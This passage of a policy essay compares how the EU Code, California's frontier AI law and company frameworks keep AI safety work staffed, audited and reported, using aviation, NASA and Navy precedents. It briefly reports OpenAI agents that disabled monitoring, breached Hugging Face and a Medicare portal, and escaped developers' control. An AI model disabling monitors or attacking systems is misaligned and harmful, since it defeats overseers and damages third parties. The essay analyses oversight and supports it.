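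### Legal duties in Europe and California

The EU Code is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its drafters expected those obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Three of its measures deal directly with keeping safety work going.

Its measure on responsibility divides the work between a board committee that oversees risk, the executives who run research and products, another executive who monitors them, and auditors who check whether the arrangements work. The monitoring executive must not also run research or products. Under the measure on resources, a company's management bodies must make sure these people have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The measure on risk culture lists signs of a healthy culture, such as staff reporting in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns.

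These measures would have exposed some of the problems at Uber, where the head of operations was also the safety manager. They would have helped less with NASA's problem, because the Code doesn't prevent a company from funding its safety team out of the budget of the project the team checks.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any significant change within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

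OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's response to both sets of rules.

| Subject | What the EU Code expects | What OpenAI's framework states |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the framework | At least every 12 months, or sooner if it may no longer be adequate | At least every 12 months |
| Reports on the most capable models | A new version at least every six months, with some exceptions | A decision every six months on whether to write one |
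| Responsibility | Named roles at several levels, with monitoring kept apart from research and products | One company responsible in the United States and one in the EU, whose board oversees risk there |
| Resources | Appropriate staff, money, information and computing power | No staffing or budget figures |
| Incidents | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report | A response plan, with reports "within the required deadlines" |

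Under the Code, a developer can skip a six-monthly report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. OpenAI's exception applies if capabilities have not *materially* changed, and it does not mention tendencies. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model flatter people without making it much more capable, so OpenAI's wording might not require a new report after a similar change. The company does promise a separate update if anything seriously undermines its reasons for considering a model safe.

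OpenAI commits to responding to security incidents around the clock, but the framework does not state how many people do this work. The published document is a summary, and the full version, which the EU's AI Office has a right to see, may contain more. A reader of the summary could not tell whether the company had doubled or halved its safety staff since the last review.

The framework had been public for about two months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It covers internally used models in only some cases, and readers could not have learned from it that OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests without its usual monitors.

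Enforcement also needs staff. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and technical investigators. In November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. He accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both kinds of claim long predate the new act. OpenAI objected that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

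The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from risky ones. A court order could last longer than a voluntary promise because OpenAI could not revise it alone. But no court has tested the allegations, and California sued four months after the hack.

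### Assessors inside the laboratories

Companies have long let outsiders test their models but controlled much of what the public learned. OpenAI, for example, said in survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had the final say over which of the testers' findings appeared in the reports it released with its models.

In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI then narrowed those gaps. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the testers could not independently disclose what it had removed, nor had they verified the fixes.

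In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies with access like an employee's. The two companies carried this out differently.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
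| Access | Tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Selected models, alignment tests and results |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information, with a few exceptions | OpenAI chooses the staff; others may talk only with its involvement | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can remove information in narrow categories | Two reports; OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information | No public results on models used only internally |

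Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report, says that Anthropic generally keeps details of its models' architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for competitors. METR also keeps the evaluation team's work from its researchers on other projects. These precautions are reasonable, and they limit a study of staffing or ignored alerts less than a study of model design.

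METR can also state publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they covered. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

Apollo's terms are stricter about what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo saying it can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which is a useful protection, but readers would not learn what the employee had said.

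The most serious limit may be that assessors can speak only to staff OpenAI has approved. Under this restriction, an assessor might never have met the team that saw warning signs before the Hugging Face incident. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also criticised the lack of access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

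The assessments also cover different things. METR can publish its views on Anthropic's models and safety practices. At OpenAI, METR is studying one large training run, Transluce is studying the company's alignment tests, and Apollo is studying whether models might covertly work against their developers. According to thezvi, none of OpenAI's assessors is responsible for checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. They could find a serious flaw in a model and still miss that OpenAI had moved half of an alert team to another project.

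Even METR's team at Anthropic has only six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security researcher Jacob Krell argued that this is too few to audit a frontier laboratory and that they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. They can still do far more than the three outsiders who reviewed the Hugging Face incident. Those reviewers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, or at most 18 working days between them, while six people working for a year would have about 1,300.

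METR's earlier reviews suggest that such a team can show readers how well a company's conclusions are supported. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) pointed out that one of Anthropic's findings about risk rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. A reader who saw only the conclusion might have assumed that the evidence was much stronger.

### Who pays the assessors, and what happens when they leave

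Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it, according to Clubic. METR relies mainly on donations and does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as acknowledging that developers had given it computing credits and non-public access. Evaluators need both to do their work, so a company can put pressure on an evaluator it doesn't pay by threatening to withhold them.

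The marketing firm Stan Ventures reported that in an earlier programme of outside testing, OpenAI paid testers or subsidised their computing, and that payment did not depend on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please OpenAI, but a tester who wants another contract may still avoid offending it. thezvi compared the role of Goodfire, OpenAI's fourth assessor, to contract work because it will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers.

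An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives good evidence that payment arrangements matter. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks on their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central fund alone contributed. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, but random assignment would be harder because few people have the necessary expertise.

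Assessors can also lose their access, since no known law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep them in its offices, and the work at OpenAI has short fixed terms. A company that follows the EU Code must give outside evaluators free access to its most capable released models and normally can't delay publication of a vulnerability for more than 30 business days. But this access doesn't cover internal messages, staff or unreleased models.

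When a public company in the United States dismisses its auditor, or the auditor resigns, the company must announce the change within four business days. The auditor also writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. AI companies could promise to announce the end of an assessment in the same way. Otherwise the public might not find out until months later, when an expected report fails to appear.

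### Protected reporting of mistakes

Assessors can't watch every team, so organisations also depend on employees to report problems. People in aviation learned this from a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

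The FAA set up a reporting system in response, but pilots did not want to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA has run it since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in reports, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

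Protecting people who report problems matters because many hazards appear several times before they cause harm. Suppose ten people see the same problem at different times. If each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. If protection raises each person's chance to 30%, the chance of at least one report rises to 97%.

A confidential reporting channel does not work well in an organisation that ignores what people tell it. NASA had its own anonymous reporting system before the Columbia shuttle accident, but the accident board's interviews showed that people still had difficulty getting dissenting opinions to senior managers.

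AI has several partial equivalents. The EU Code sets deadlines for companies to report serious incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement. If the five-day deadline had applied to OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, the company would have had to report to a regulator by 17 August at the latest, whereas it emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September.

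The Code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not stop others from using a company's disclosures in court. California's complaint against OpenAI mentions the company's account of agents that had disabled monitoring. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reported that the state counts at least 80 occasions on which OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should publish less. But the state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little beyond public information, and a general immunity could protect a company that concealed serious failures.

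Aviation deals with this conflict by protecting people who report small mistakes, such as a pilot who misread a chart, while still letting victims sue the airline after a crash. AI has no widely used system of this kind. California's act and the EU Code protect whistleblowers, but whistleblowing usually means accusing an employer of something serious. Engineers also need somewhere to report their own small mistakes, such as dismissing an alert too quickly.

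Fear of dismissal may discourage such reports. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders on safety. Thezvi argued that the firings could make others more reluctant to speak, whether or not the decision was justified.

A reporting system like aviation's would be harder to keep anonymous in AI. There are many airlines, so removing an airline's name from a report usually hides which one it concerns. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a description of an unusual monitoring system could be enough to identify one of them. A neutral body might have to publish general lessons instead of individual reports.

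### The case against more procedure

Each of these arrangements adds meetings, documents or reviews, and, as Barkett and colleagues argue, an organisation can complete them all and still drift. The Columbia accident is strong evidence for this. The accident board wrote that independent checks had given way to "detailed processes that produce massive amounts of data and unwarranted consensus". When engineers asked for pictures of possible damage to the shuttle in orbit, managers spent at least as much time making sure the rules for such requests were followed as asking why anyone wanted a picture.

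Procedures also need time from the same staff. Suppose an AI company starts 500 research jobs a week and needs an approved safety case for each. Five full-time reviewers would have 24 minutes per case, including any questions to the team. They would probably start approving standard wording, and researchers would learn which wording gets approved. The company could avoid this by grouping routine jobs under one safety case and spending the reviewers' time on the unusual ones, provided somebody checks that jobs are in the right group.

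Regulators have this staffing problem too. The EU Code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They praised the office's employees but wrote that constant urgent deadlines left nobody with the job of following new developments in AI. Governments can also withdraw support. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents at chemical plants.

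Some safety procedures have lasted, which is a reason to choose them carefully. In 1963 the US Navy lost the submarine Thresher and the 129 people aboard. Within two months it started SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding and help submarines recover from it. The only nuclear submarine the Navy has lost since then, the Scorpion in 1968, was not SUBSAFE certified. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia found that SUBSAFE's requirements were clear and achievable, and that the Navy granted few exceptions to them. A separate organisation verified compliance, the programme was relatively immune to budget pressure, and training used the lost submarines as examples.

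SUBSAFE also has a narrow purpose, which probably helps keep its paperwork from growing. An AI company could likewise start with a short list of protections that nobody may switch off without independent approval. It would have to revise the list much more often than the Navy does, because AI models change far faster than submarines. Managers could use any revision to remove a protection they found inconvenient.
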